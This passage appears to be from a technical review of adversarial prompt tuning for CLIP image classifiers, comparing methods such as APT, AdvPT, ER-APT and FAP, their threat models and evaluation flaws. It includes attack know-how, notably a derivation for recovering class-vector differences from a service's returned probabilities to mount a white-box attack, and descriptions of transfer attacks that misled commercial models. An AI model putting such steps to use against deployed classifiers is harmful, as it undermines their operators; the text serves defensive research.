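With a fixed attack prompt, the trainer can attack each image once and cache the result, as AdvPT does. But robust accuracy then rises by only 2 points over the hand-written prompt, compared with 10 points when the attacks target the current prompt. Clean accuracy also falls. A plausible reason is that the fixed attack shifts the images of each class in a consistent way, so the vectors adapt to that shift, which is absent from clean images and from attacks on the new prompt.

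Perturbing the prompt as well as the image brings no clear gain. With a very small $\alpha'$, the prompt hardly changes and the results match those for the current prompt, while a large $\alpha'$ lowers robustness by about 2 points with shared vectors. This makes sense because the attacker can change only the image at test time. The joint attack also needs extra passes through the text encoder at every step, so APT uses the current prompt by default.

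Unlike the fixed-prompt attack, AdvPT's attack ignores the class text. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models via Adversarial Mixture Prompt Tuning*, retrained AdvPT under APT's conditions. With 16 images per class and ε = 4/255, AdvPT's robust accuracy was 13.1% under PGD-100 and 11.4% under AutoAttack, compared with 20.3% and 15.7% for APT. AdvPT's clean accuracy was slightly higher, at 53.0% against 51.1%. On ImageNet, Pets and EuroSAT, its robust accuracy under PGD-100 was slightly lower than that of the hand-written prompt.

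AdvPT's attacks may account for little of even its 13.1% robust accuracy. Li and colleagues also trained an ordinary CoOp prompt on clean images and compared it with APT's shared prompt on each dataset. APT's robust accuracy was higher by 3.5 points (on ImageNet) to 16.8 points (on EuroSAT), and its clean accuracy was lower by 1.3 to 7.9 points. On cars, aircraft and dishes, it lost more clean accuracy than it gained in robustness. On average, APT gained about 7 points of robust accuracy and lost about 4 of clean accuracy, which puts the CoOp prompt at roughly 55% clean and 13% robust, almost the same as AdvPT. The figures come from two papers whose settings don't match exactly, but they suggest that stored attacks add very little to ordinary prompt learning when the attacker knows the prompt.

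### Shared or class-specific vectors

A shared prompt has 8,192 trainable parameters. Class-specific prompts have that many for each class, which comes to about 300,000 for the 37 breeds in Pets and 8.2 million for ImageNet. The extra parameters help when there is enough training data. With one image per class, the shared prompt is ahead by 5 points in clean accuracy and 3 points in robust accuracy at ε = 4/255. With the full training sets, class-specific prompts are ahead by 4.5 and 2.2 points, respectively.

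The pattern does not hold on every dataset. At every amount of data tested, class-specific prompts did better on Flowers and the shared prompt did better on ImageNet. Class-specific prompts have no vectors for classes missing from training, whereas a shared prompt can be used with any class name.

The title of the APT paper refers to a shared prompt made of one vector, which takes the place of one word. With 16 images per class, this vector raises clean accuracy from 33.0% to 43.6% and robust accuracy from 10.3% to 16.8%. Sixteen shared vectors reach 51.1% and 20.2%. The length of class-specific prompts doesn't affect robustness, probably because even one vector per class means more trainable parameters than 16 shared vectors on most datasets. Whether the class name comes at the front, middle or end of the prompt hardly matters either.

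Lengthening the prompt further is less useful than adding prompts. Zhao and colleagues compared one prompt of 64 vectors with four prompts of 16 vectors each on five datasets, and the four prompts were 4.3 points more robust on average. Their method, AMPT, usually trains eight prompts. A small network uses the image's embedding to weight each prompt's class vectors.

With shared vectors and all the data, Zhao and colleagues report 25.9% robust accuracy for AMPT and 23.7% for APT at ε = 4/255. More than half of this gain comes from EuroSAT, where they report 24.5% for APT under PGD-100 but 29.8% under AutoAttack. Accuracy should be lower under AutoAttack, the stronger attack, so the PGD-100 figure is probably too low and AMPT's real advantage is probably smaller. With class-specific vectors, AMPT's gain over APT is only 0.3 points.

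### Results on 11 datasets

The 11 datasets are those used to test CoOp. They comprise the eight from the AdvPT tests, Caltech101, a dataset of car models and a dataset of aircraft models. Li and colleagues trained on 1, 4 or 16 images per class and on the full training sets, except for ImageNet, where they used at most 100 images per class. The image encoder is a ViT-B/32 with weights from TeCoA. It divides each image into larger patches than ViT-B/16 does.

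They compared APT with adversarial visual prompting and a robust linear layer. The visual prompt here is a learned border of pixels around the image. The linear layer replaces the text encoder and is trained against attacks aimed at the layer itself. The table shows clean and robust accuracy in per cent under PGD-100 at ε = 4/255, for an attacker who knows everything the defender has learned. The hand-written prompt needs no training, and its accuracy is 33.0% clean and 10.3% robust throughout.

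| Training images per class | Visual prompting | Robust linear layer | APT, shared | APT, class-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.2, 10.5 | 19.2, 8.5 | 33.1, 11.4 | 28.1, 8.1 |
| 4 | 32.4, 10.8 | 32.4, 13.9 | 41.8, 15.2 | 41.9, 14.4 |
| 16 | 32.7, 11.3 | 51.5, 22.9 | 51.1, 20.2 | 54.2, 20.7 |
| All data | 34.4, 13.1 | 54.9, 27.5 | 54.9, 24.8 | 59.4, 27.0 |

When trained on all the data, class-specific APT beats the hand-written prompt by 26.4 points in clean accuracy and 16.7 points in robust accuracy. At the smaller perturbation budget of 1/255, it raises clean accuracy from 45.2% to 73.5% and robust accuracy from 32.1% to 57.1%.

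At 4/255, all the scores are lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-100, but most of the gain remains. The hand-written prompt scores 8.6%, shared APT 19.7% and class-specific APT 22.5%. The gain from class-specific prompts is 13.9 points, down from 16.7 under PGD-100, so the PGD-100 figure was a modest overestimate.

The averages combine very different datasets. In the rerun by Zhao and colleagues, class-specific APT with all the data reaches 65% robust accuracy under PGD-100 on Caltech101 and 55% on Flowers, but only 13% on cars, 12% on ImageNet and 9% on aircraft. With 16 images per class, shared APT adds only 1.1 points of clean accuracy and 1.9 of robust accuracy on ImageNet, because TeCoA had already fitted the encoder to that dataset with the hand-written prompt. On the other datasets, the prompt also has to make up for an encoder and text that fit the task poorly. The hand-written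 prompt classifies only 10% of the clean car pictures correctly, which leaves a lot of room for improvement unrelated to attacks.

The linear layer is the most informative comparison because it shows what the text encoder contributes. With one image per class, it does worse than the untrained hand-written prompt. A new linear layer starts with no information about the classes, whereas APT starts with their names. With more data, the linear layer overtakes APT in robustness, beating class-specific prompts by 2.2 points at 16 images per class and by 0.5 points with all the data. Its clean accuracy remains lower than theirs.

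The number of parameters does not explain this difference. A class-specific prompt with one vector has 512 trainable numbers per class, the same as the linear layer's weights. With 16 images per class, such a prompt reaches 53.8% clean and 20.8% robust accuracy, while the linear layer reaches 51.5% and 22.9%. The text encoder therefore helps with scarce data and with clean accuracy, but these results provide no evidence that it makes the classifier more robust when data is plentiful. ImageNet is an exception because the linear layer underfitted there, even when Li and colleagues trained it for 50 epochs instead of 20.

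Visual prompting improves robustness by less than 3 points even with all the data. Adding it to a trained shared prompt raises robust accuracy from 24.8% to 25.3% and lowers clean accuracy from 54.9% to 54.2%.

### Why APT needs a robust encoder

All of these results start from an encoder that TeCoA had already made robust. In an appendix, Li and colleagues report that without such an encoder, APT either failed to improve on the hand-written prompt or collapsed during training. The visual prompt and the linear layer did not work well on standard CLIP either.

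Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models*, trained APT on a standard ViT-B/32 with 16 images per class and tested it on the same 11 datasets at ε = 1/255. Robust accuracy under PGD-100 was 6.4%, against 4.3% for the hand-written prompt. On the TeCoA encoder, APT reaches 49.0% at the same ε and with the same amount of data. Jia and colleagues trained for 10 epochs instead of 200, which may explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it. In a separate run of 5 epochs on ImageNet, APT's clean accuracy was 12.2%, compared with 62.1% for the hand-written prompt. This looks like the collapse that the appendix describes.

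Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the small number of trainable values compared with the size of the encoders. It matters at least as much that those values are in the text prompt, which cannot reduce how far an attack moves the image's embedding. With standard CLIP, even a small change to the pixels can move the embedding across almost any boundary the prompt could set, so a good prompt may not exist.

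The loss function could then produce the collapse by itself. Suppose there are 37 classes and the attacker can always reduce the probability of the correct one to 1%. The loss is $-\log 0.01 \approx 4.6$. If the prompt made all the class vectors identical, every class would get a probability of 1/37 whatever the attacker did, and the loss would be only $\log 37 \approx 3.6$. Training would therefore favour a prompt that makes the classes indistinguishable. With a robust encoder, the attack moves the embedding less, so a prompt that places the class boundaries well can reach a lower loss than one that makes the class vectors identical.

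Experiments outside text prompting fit this explanation. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, used adversarial training to adapt pretrained vision transformers, updating either all the weights or only a few parameters. They trained with PGD-7 and tested with PGD-10, both at ε = 8/255, on two datasets of everyday objects, CIFAR10 and Caltech256. Starting from standard encoders, training only a linear layer gave less than 5% robust accuracy on both datasets, and no method that updated only a few parameters exceeded 20% on Caltech256. Training all the weights worked best. CLIP's pretraining gave no more robustness than standard training on ImageNet, despite using a much larger training set.

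Starting from a robust encoder changed the ranking. On a standard-sized vision transformer, visual prompts now averaged 51% over the two datasets, training all the weights 44%, and the linear layer 42%. Training a small number of parameters was thus enough once the encoder was robust. Hua and colleagues estimated that on Caltech256, adversarial training of the linear layer supplied only 13% of the final robustness and the encoder supplied the rest. A text prompt resembles a linear layer in this respect, because both work on embeddings that they cannot change.

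This dependence qualifies the claim that APT needs few resources, because someone must first fine-tune the image encoder on attacked images. They need to do this only once and can then train prompts for many tasks. The fine-tuning also lowers clean accuracy. With hand-written prompts, standard CLIP averages 61.9% on the 11 datasets in the tests by Jia and colleagues, while the TeCoA encoder used for ε = 4/255 averages 33.0%. Class-specific APT trained on all the data raises the TeCoA encoder's average to 59.4%. Most of this gain recovers accuracy lost in the fine-tuning, and it requires labelled data from each task.

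TeCoA is no longer the strongest starting point. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP-type model from scratch on attacked images and report robustness on ImageNet about 20% above the best earlier models. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation and fine-tunes the image encoder on attacked web images and their captions instead of ImageNet classes. It gives better robustness than earlier fine-tuning methods. A stronger encoder should raise APT's scores, but APT's gain over a hand-written prompt could shrink if the encoder also fits the tasks better before prompt tuning.

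### More varied attacks: ER-APT

APT trains on one attacked version of each image at a time, which it finds by following the gradient from one starting point. Jia and colleagues argue that these attacks vary too little, and that following the gradient may miss the most damaging changes because the loss surface is uneven. Their method, ER-APT, combines PGD with an evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidate attacks, selects the best and produces variations of them.

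For each image, ER-APT begins with nine random changes within the permitted range. It then repeats the following procedure twice:

1. Every candidate takes one PGD step.
2. The three candidates with the highest loss survive.
3. Each survivor produces a mutated copy, with random noise of up to a tenth of ε added to every pixel value.
4. Three further candidates come from crossover, which takes a randomly weighted average of two survivors.

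The survivors, the copies and the averages make up the next population of nine. After the last round, prompt training uses only the three survivors.

The loss has one term for classifying clean images correctly and another for keeping the predictions on clean and attacked images similar. Their weights start at 1.0 and 1.5. After two epochs, ER-APT begins shifting weight toward the term that is falling more slowly. If the first term falls to 80% of its previous value and the second to 90%, the weights become about 0.95 and 1.58. The adjustments are small unless the two terms fall at very different rates.

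Jia and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the population. If its average loss is at most $\gamma$, and the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, they bound the loss at any other permitted change by $\gamma+L\eta$, where $\eta$ is the distance from that change to the nearest candidate. They say that mutation and crossover keep $\eta$ small, but nine candidates cannot do this in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. If we choose a different pixel value for each candidate and set it to the end of the permitted range farther from that candidate's value, we get a permitted change at least ε from all nine. The clean image alone is already within ε of every permitted change, so the population covers the range no better.

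In their tests at ε = 1/255 with 16 images per class, ER-APT reaches 66.6% clean accuracy and 36.2% robust accuracy under PGD-100, compared with 60.7% and 6.4% for APT. The gain of almost 30 points in robust accuracy is weak evidence for the evolutionary search, because ER-APT also puts learned prompts into the image encoder and APT does not. These image-encoder prompts probably explain why ER-APT works on standard CLIP, at least at this small perturbation budget.

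A fairer baseline is FAP, introduced in *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024). It also has prompts in both encoders and a similar two-part loss, but it generates its attacks with ordinary PGD. FAP reaches 65.3% clean and 34.6% robust accuracy. ER-APT beats it by 1.3 and 1.6 points respectively, but takes 1.4 to 1.7 times as long to train. Both methods use two attack steps, but ER-APT runs them on nine candidates per image, so plain PGD with several random starts might produce part of the gain.

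Removing the evolutionary search hurts ER-APT more than removing the adjustable weights. But population size matters little. On Pets, robust accuracy is 43.1% with six candidates, 43.5% with nine and 43.2% with fifteen. If variety were the main reason for the improvement, a larger population should help more.

Jia and colleagues report a larger advantage for ER-APT under AutoAttack, with an average of 40.7% against 37.5% for FAP, but these figures are hard to accept. Both averages are higher than under PGD-100, a weaker attack. ER-APT's score on ImageNet rises from 24% under PGD-100 to 42% under AutoAttack, while its score on Caltech101 falls from 71% to 27%. The columns may be in the wrong order, but that would not explain the higher averages.

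## White-box and black-box results, and what the attacker knows

AdvPT's published scores are hard to compare with APT's because the two papers assume different attackers. For a classifier made of CLIP and a learned text prompt, the tests fall into three groups, according to what the attacker has:

- **Other models only.** The attacker has to rely on transfer from a model they do have, called the surrogate.
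- **CLIP's encoders, but not the learned prompt.** This is the attacker in the AdvPT paper, who has to guess a prompt in order to aim at the class text.
- **The encoders and the prompt.** The attacker can compute the exact gradient of the defender's own loss.

CLIP's weights are public, so an attacker is limited to crafting adversarial images on other models only if the defender has changed the encoder or hidden which one it is.

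Recent papers still differ on what the attacker knows. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, define the attack with the class vectors of the learned prompt, so their attacker knows the prompt. *TAME* (2026) describes a white-box attacker who knows the model's architecture and parameters and alters the image before inference. The defender may then use any defence, and the definition leaves open whether the attacker knows about it.

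### What a wrong prompt costs the attacker

In *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, Li and colleagues measured how much the attacker's choice of prompt matters. They ran PGD-100 with every combination of classifier prompt and attack prompt from a set of six untrained prompts. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent on a ViT-B/32, averaged over 11 datasets. The scores match those for the TeCoA encoder at ε = 4/255.

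| Classifier's prompt | Attack: class name only | Attack: "a photo of a" | Attack: "an image of a" | Attack: "this is a photo of a" | Attack: random letters | Attack: random digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 9.97 | 10.47 | 10.53 | 10.62 | 12.18 | 11.25 |
| "a photo of a" | 11.32 | 10.40 | 10.59 | 10.67 | 13.61 | 12.56 |
| "an image of a" | 11.16 | 10.47 | 10.42 | 10.71 | 13.40 | 12.36 |
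| "this is a photo of a" | 11.45 | 10.55 | 10.70 | 10.61 | 13.81 | 12.61 |
| Random letters | 9.52 | 9.72 | 9.73 | 9.77 | 8.53 | 9.59 |
| Random digits | 9.89 | 10.16 | 10.16 | 10.23 | 11.07 | 9.40 |

In five of the six rows, the attack is strongest when its prompt matches the classifier's. The exception is "this is a photo of a", where attacking with "a photo of a" is stronger by only 0.06 points. Li and colleagues conclude that attackers need the prompt to construct a strong attack, but this seems overstated for hand-written prompts. Choosing the wrong one of the three phrases about a photo or an image weakens the attack by at most 0.3 points. Only a very poor guess, such as random letters, weakens it by as much as 3 points.

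A learned prompt is much harder to guess. Li and colleagues repeated the test on APT prompts trained on all the data, at ε = 4/255. With shared vectors, robust accuracy was 24.8% when the attacker used the learned prompt and 35.3% to 37.9% when the attacker used one of the six untrained prompts. With class-specific vectors, it was 27.0% with the learned prompt and 42.0% to 44.2% with an untrained one. Keeping the learned prompt secret therefore raised robust accuracy by at least 10 points for the shared prompt and 15 for the class-specific one.

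An attacker who doesn't know the prompt can still do a lot of damage. Clean accuracy with the shared prompt is 54.9%. The matched attack lowers it by about 30 percentage points, and the strongest mismatched attack lowers it by about 20. The six substitute prompts are also crude, and none was trained by the attacker.

Li and colleagues ran this comparison to check for gradient masking, in which a defence seems robust only because its gradients mislead the attacker. In that case, attacks computed with another prompt could work better than direct ones. They work worse, which suggests that the 24.8% is not caused by gradient masking.

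Work on fine-tuning the encoder provides similar evidence. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked pictures of six kinds of animal using the sentence "A photo of a {label}". Every attack lowered the image's similarity to that sentence. When they replaced the sentence with descriptions from a language model, such as one comparing a platypus to a beaver with a duck's bill, only 64.8% of the attacks lowered the similarity. The share fell to 28.6% when they used a method that compares the descriptions with crops of the image, though this changes the image processing as well as the text. These figures measure how often similarity fell, not how often the label was wrong.

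The same paper describes an attack, designed to produce better training images, that could also help an attacker who doesn't know the learned prompt. It lowers the image's average similarity to many descriptions of the class, so it depends less on any particular wording. The attacker could do the same with a set of prompts they had trained themselves.

### AdvPT under AutoAttack, with the prompt unknown

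AdvPT's original AutoAttack scores, like its PGD-40 scores, assume that the attacker does not have the learned prompt. Zhang and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 16/255 for PGD-40 but give none for AutoAttack. Under AutoAttack, AdvPT averaged 17.3% on ViT-B/16 and 15.3% on ViT-L/14, compared with zero for undefended CLIP. These scores are well below its 37.0% and 52.2% under PGD-40. ViT-L/14's advantage under PGD-40 disappears under AutoAttack, which aims at the class text.

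The next table sorts the datasets by how much AdvPT raised clean accuracy on ViT-B/16. The gains are in percentage points, and the AutoAttack columns give AdvPT's robust accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | ViT-B/16, clean gain | ViT-B/16, AutoAttack | ViT-L/14, clean gain | ViT-L/14, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD | 23.5 | 28.9 | 19.7 | 25.7 |
| EuroSAT | 20.3 | 27.5 | 21.1 | 29.5 |
| Flowers | 16.2 | 23.3 | 18.3 | 19.2 |
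| UCF101 | 10.3 | 18.5 | 12.3 | 17.0 |
| SUN397 | 8.1 | 17.6 | 8.8 | 15.5 |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | 11.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Pets | 2.2 | 7.2 | −0.7 | 3.3 |
| Food101 | −1.7 | 4.4 | −0.1 | 3.3 |

On ViT-B/16, the datasets rank in the same order by robust accuracy as by gain in clean accuracy. The same is true on ViT-L/14, except that Pets and Food101 tie.

This may be because AutoAttack's standard code skips any image that the model already misclassifies. If Zhang and colleagues ran it on CLIP with the hand-written prompt, the skipped images would have reached AdvPT unaltered. AdvPT classifies many of those images correctly, and each one would count as a success against AutoAttack. AdvPT's gain in clean accuracy is a lower bound on the share of such images. If this explanation is right, at least 10 of the 17.3 points on ViT-B/16, and at least 10 of the 15.3 on ViT-L/14, come from images that AutoAttack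 skipped.

Zhang and colleagues do not describe this part of their set-up, so this explanation is a conjecture. A less damaging explanation is that clean accuracy rises most where tuning moves the class vectors furthest, and that an attack on the hand-written prompt fails more often there. Under both explanations, the scores depend on the attacker using the wrong prompt.

### The 2025 re-test, with the prompt known

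In *NAP-Tuning*, the 2025 follow-up to AdvPT, Zhang and colleagues call their original threat model restricted and replace it with one in which the attacker has both encoders and the learned prompt. The attack now maximises the cross-entropy loss of the defender's own classifier. They also reduce the perturbation budget for the white-box tests from 16/255 to 1/255, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store. The table gives average accuracy over 11 datasets, in per cent. M-Attack is a transfer attack that doesn't use the prompt.

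| Encoder and prompt | Clean | PGD-100, ε = 1/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 1/255 | M-Attack, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, hand-written | 65.3 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 25.4 |
| ViT-B/16, AdvPT | 73.9 | 4.4 | 0.1 | 31.1 |
| ViT-B/32, hand-written | 62.0 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 22.5 |
| ViT-B/32, AdvPT | 73.3 | 6.3 | 0.1 | 27.6 |

Under both white-box attacks, AdvPT is no better than no defence. Under PGD-100, it does slightly worse than no defence on ViT-B/16 and slightly better on ViT-B/32, so neither difference means much. On ViT-B/16, its robust accuracy under PGD-100 is far below the hand-written prompt's on Food101 (0.9% against 14.4%) and somewhat above it on DTD (6.6% against 2.0%). Under AutoAttack, its robust accuracy is at most 0.6% on every dataset with either encoder.

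Part of the drop from the original results comes from a change in the attack's goal rather than from the attacker knowing the prompt. Undefended CLIP helps to isolate the effect of the new goal, since its prompt was never secret. On the eight datasets common to both papers, its average accuracy on ViT-B/16 fell from 13.6% under the original PGD-40 to 4.6% under the new PGD-100, even though the perturbation budget was one-sixteenth the size. Aiming at the class text therefore makes the attack much stronger by itself. AdvPT fell from 37.0% to 2.5% on the same datasets, losing its entire lead over undefended CLIP.

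This is expected when a text prompt is used with a standard image encoder, because attacks can still move the image's embedding as easily as before. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks shift the embedding by an average distance of 8.67 for undefended CLIP and 8.63 for AdvPT. Methods that also put prompts into the image encoder reduce this distance and do much better in the same comparison. APT's results with TeCoA's weights show that a robust encoder helps too.

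### Attacks built on other models

*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) argues that transfer attacks should be taken seriously because companies often keep their deployed models secret, and these attacks don't require many costly and suspicious queries. Zhang and colleagues tested AdvPT against a transfer attack called RAP, from *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022). RAP looks for an altered image that still fools the surrogate after a second perturbation designed to undo the attack. Such images lie in flat regions of the loss, where small differences between the surrogate and the target should matter less.

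The surrogate was a ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. For the other datasets, Zhang and colleagues added a final layer and trained it on each dataset, so this attacker knows the task and has labelled images for it. They ran 400 iterations, as in the RAP paper. That paper's budget is 16/255, but Zhang and colleagues do not state the budget for their own test. The table gives the results on ViT-B/16, with the hand-written prompt first and AdvPT second. The last column is the difference between clean and attacked accuracy.

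| Dataset | Accuracy under RAP, % | Gain, points | Fall from clean accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 60.7 → 79.0 | 18.3 | 10.7 → 8.6 |
| Pets | 79.9 → 81.8 | 1.9 | 9.2 → 9.5 |
| Food101 | 68.3 → 68.7 | 0.4 | 17.8 → 15.7 |
| SUN397 | 55.4 → 60.0 | 4.6 | 7.2 → 10.7 |
| DTD | 33.5 → 50.5 | 17.0 | 10.9 → 17.4 |
| EuroSAT | 19.2 → 40.6 | 21.4 | 28.6 → 27.5 |
| UCF101 | 56.4 → 66.0 | 9.6 | 10.3 → 11.0 |
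| ImageNet | 28.6 → 30.2 | 1.6 | 37.5 → 38.9 |
| Average | 50.2 → 59.6 | 9.4 | 16.5 → 17.4 |

AdvPT raises accuracy under RAP on every dataset, by 0.4 to 21.4 points, but most of this gain comes from higher clean accuracy. On Flowers, accuracy under attack rises by 18.3 points, while the accuracy lost to the attack shrinks by only 2.1 points, from 10.7 to 8.6. On five of the eight datasets, the attack lowers accuracy more with AdvPT than without it, and the average drop is also slightly larger. The results are similar for ViT-L/14, where AdvPT raises accuracy under attack by an average of 10.2 points, but the average drop is 12.1 points with AdvPT and 11.8 without it.

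If we instead compare the share of clean accuracy that survives, AdvPT is slightly ahead on ViT-B/16, keeping 77% against 75%. By either measure, AdvPT shows little resistance to RAP beyond what a classifier that fits the dataset better would explain. Running RAP against an ordinary CoOp prompt would be a good check, since CoOp has higher clean accuracy and no adversarial training.

M-Attack, the transfer attack in the 2025 re-test, comes from *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025). It picks a second image as its target and moves the attacked picture's embedding towards the target's. At each step it takes a random crop of the attacked picture and averages the similarity over several surrogate models. It uses no class names or prompts. At 8/255, images computed on CLIP models alone misled the commercial model GPT-4o in 82% of cases, but misled Claude 3.5 in only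 5%.

In the re-test on ViT-B/16, AdvPT averaged 31.1% accuracy under M-Attack, against 25.4% for undefended CLIP. This 5.7-point gain is smaller than the 8.6-point gain in clean accuracy, so the attack again lowers accuracy more with AdvPT (by 42.8 points) than without it (by 39.9). The results vary a lot by dataset. AdvPT raises accuracy under attack from 26.9% to 45.8% on UCF101 but lowers it from 16.8% to 8.8% on EuroSAT.

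It is also doubtful that M-Attack was a black-box attack here. Its default surrogates are three CLIP models, which include both encoders in the re-test, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32. Zhang and colleagues do not name the surrogates they used. If they kept the defaults, the attacker had the target's own image encoder and lacked only the prompt.

### When a secret prompt is a reasonable assumption

If a company runs the classifier on its own servers, trains the prompt on private images and returns only a label, most attackers would have to work without the prompt. Some would reuse images that already fool public CLIP. Tests in which the attacker doesn't know the prompt are relevant to this case.

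The assumption fails if the company ships the classifier inside an app or publishes the prompt, since anyone can then extract or download it. It also fails if the service returns precise class probabilities. Write $\hat w_i$ and $\hat f(x)$ for the class vectors and the image embedding scaled to length one. CLIP's formula for the probabilities then gives

$$\tau\,\log\frac{p_i(x)}{p_j(x)}=(\hat w_i-\hat w_j)\cdot\hat f(x).$$

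An attacker with the public image encoder can compute $\hat f(x)$ for any picture, and the service supplies the left-hand side. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in the 512 unknown numbers of $\hat w_i-\hat w_j$. With 512 pictures whose embeddings are linearly independent, the attacker can solve for the differences between all the class vectors. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss depends on the class vectors only through these differences, so the attacker can run a white-box attack without seeing the prompt vectors. Rounding the probabilities would make this harder and require more queries.

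Returning only labels prevents this calculation but not attacks that query the classifier directly. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) describes one that uses only the predicted label, and shows that surrogates trained on ImageNet improve it against CLIP ViT-L/14. The attacker needs neither the prompt nor the encoder, because the predicted labels already depend on both. Limiting the number of queries protects better against such attacks than keeping the prompt secret.

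Keeping the prompt secret also can't help against an attack that gives a cat picture the embedding of a dog picture, since no text prompt can separate the two. M-Attack works this way, and its figures probably understate what an attacker with the exact encoder could achieve, because its crops and mixture of surrogates help it transfer to unknown models but make it match the target less closely.

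## Learned prompts inside the image encoder

A text prompt hardly limits how far an attack moves the image's embedding. In the 2025 measurements by Zhang and colleagues, the average distance between the clean and attacked embeddings was 8.67 for plain CLIP and 8.63 with AdvPT, which learns a text prompt. Learned prompts inside the image encoder reduced it to 4.87, even though the encoder's weights stayed frozen. FAP, which has prompts in both encoders, reduced it to 3.58.

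The distance is only a rough guide to robustness. An encoder that gave every picture the same embedding would have a distance of zero but be useless. The distance also depends on the magnitude of the embeddings, which doesn't affect CLIP's classifications. APD, another method with prompts in both encoders, has a slightly larger distance (5.01) than image prompts alone, yet it classifies almost twice as many images correctly under PGD in the same tests.

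### From a border of pixels to every layer

The simplest image prompt is a learned border of pixels. Mao and colleagues combined one with learned vectors at the encoder's input, and Zhou and colleagues used a small version of this combination as a baseline for their method, FAP. The baseline has five input vectors and a border 30 pixels wide, which contains about 70,000 trainable numbers on a 224 × 224 image. With 16 training images per class on standard CLIP (ViT-B/32), it averaged 33.6% clean accuracy and 14.3% robust accuracy under PGD-100 at ε = 1/255 over the usual 11 datasets.

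That average includes training runs that failed outright. On Food101 and UCF101, which have about 100 classes each, clean accuracy was around 1%, no better than guessing. But a border seems to help little even when training works. In the APT tests, which started from a robust encoder, it added less than 3 points of robust accuracy.

Learned vectors inside the transformer do better, especially when every layer has its own. Layer $l$ then computes

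$$h^{(l)}=\mathrm{Layer}^{(l)}\big(\big[P^{(l)},\,h^{(l-1)}\big]\big),$$

where $h^{(l-1)}$ is the sequence of patch vectors from the previous layer, $P^{(l)}$ is the set of learned vectors for this layer, and the square brackets join the two into one sequence.

The prompts affect the patches through attention, the step in which each patch collects a weighted average of information from the whole sequence. Adding prompt vectors splits this average into two parts. For patch $i$, the output of one attention unit becomes

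$$o_i=(1-s_i)\,a_i+s_i\,b_i.$$

Here $a_i$ is the average the patch would have collected without the prompts, $b_i$ is the average over the prompts alone, and $s_i$ is the share of attention that goes to the prompts. An attack on the pixels changes $a_i$ a lot. If $b_i$ and $s_i$ stay roughly the same, that change is multiplied by $1-s_i$ in the output, which makes it smaller. Useful detail about the picture shrinks by the same proportion, which may be one reason these prompts can lower clean accuracy. An attacker who knows the prompts can also look for pixels that change $s_i$.

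In *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers*, Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024) tested whether the number of layers with prompts matters when the total number of prompt vectors is fixed. They used a plain vision transformer with a trained classification layer instead of a text encoder, and always trained 96 vectors. Robust accuracy under PGD-10 was 18.3% with all 96 at the first layer, 24.8% with 24 at each of the first four layers, and 25.2% with 8 at each of the twelve layers, so most of the gain came from the first four layers. Clean accuracy rose from 27.3% to about 40%. They argue that input prompts give the same vulnerable network a different input, while prompts at every layer change the network itself.

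FAP shows a much larger effect of depth, although prompting more layers also adds more vectors. Zhou and colleagues measured 19.0% robust accuracy on one dataset with prompts in two layers and 57.3% with prompts in all twelve. They label the dataset as car models, but the accuracies are far above their main results for cars and close to those for Flowers, so the label is probably wrong.

Whether the attacker knows the prompt matters even more here than for text prompts, because an image prompt changes the gradient that the attacker needs. Eskandar and colleagues trained input prompts on attacks computed without the prompt. On CIFAR10, robust accuracy was 87.6% when the test attack also left out the prompt, and 1.15% when the attack included it. A single-step attack without the prompt was stronger than the ten-step version, which is a typical sign of misleading gradients. Their own method,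 ADAPT, includes the prompt in the training attacks and trains the layer that converts patches into vectors. It reached 38.3% robust accuracy under PGD-10 when the attack included the prompt.

### Independent and linked prompts

A defender who puts prompts in both encoders can train the two sets separately or derive one from the other. Independent prompts have their own vectors $V^{(l)}$ in the text encoder and $P^{(l)}$ in the image encoder, and only the shared loss connects them. Linked prompts use a learned linear map. In MaPLe, a method for raising accuracy on unattacked images, the map turns text vectors into image vectors. FAP reverses the direction, so that

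$$V^{(l)}=A\,P^{(l)}.$$

The matrix $A$ is needed because the image encoder in ViT-B/32 uses vectors of length 768, while the text encoder uses vectors of length 512. A single matrix of this size has about 393,000 entries. FAP has 0.42 million trainable parameters in total, so almost all of them seem to be in the link, with only about 14,000 in the image vectors.

Linking the text and image prompts has little effect on robustness. In *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained several designs on ImageNet and attacked them with PGD-10 at ε = 1/255. Independent prompts and prompts linked from text to image both reached 22.4% accuracy on ImageNet, and FAP reached 22.3%. The design with a pixel border reached 13.6%.

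Liu and colleagues argue that a one-way link is too rigid because the prompts are the same for every image. In their method, small networks generate image prompts from the class vectors and then adjust the text prompt to suit each image. They report 58.4% on ImageNet under the same attack, but their classifier also combines predictions over 32 randomly altered copies of the image, and ten PGD steps may be too few to test a defence this random. The two-way exchange may also contribute less than its name suggests. On the texture dataset DTD, the first update raised accuracy from 38.5% to 54.5%, but the image embedding was already within about two millionths of its final value before that update, so the improvement must have come from the text side.

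### FAP: clean and attacked images in one loss

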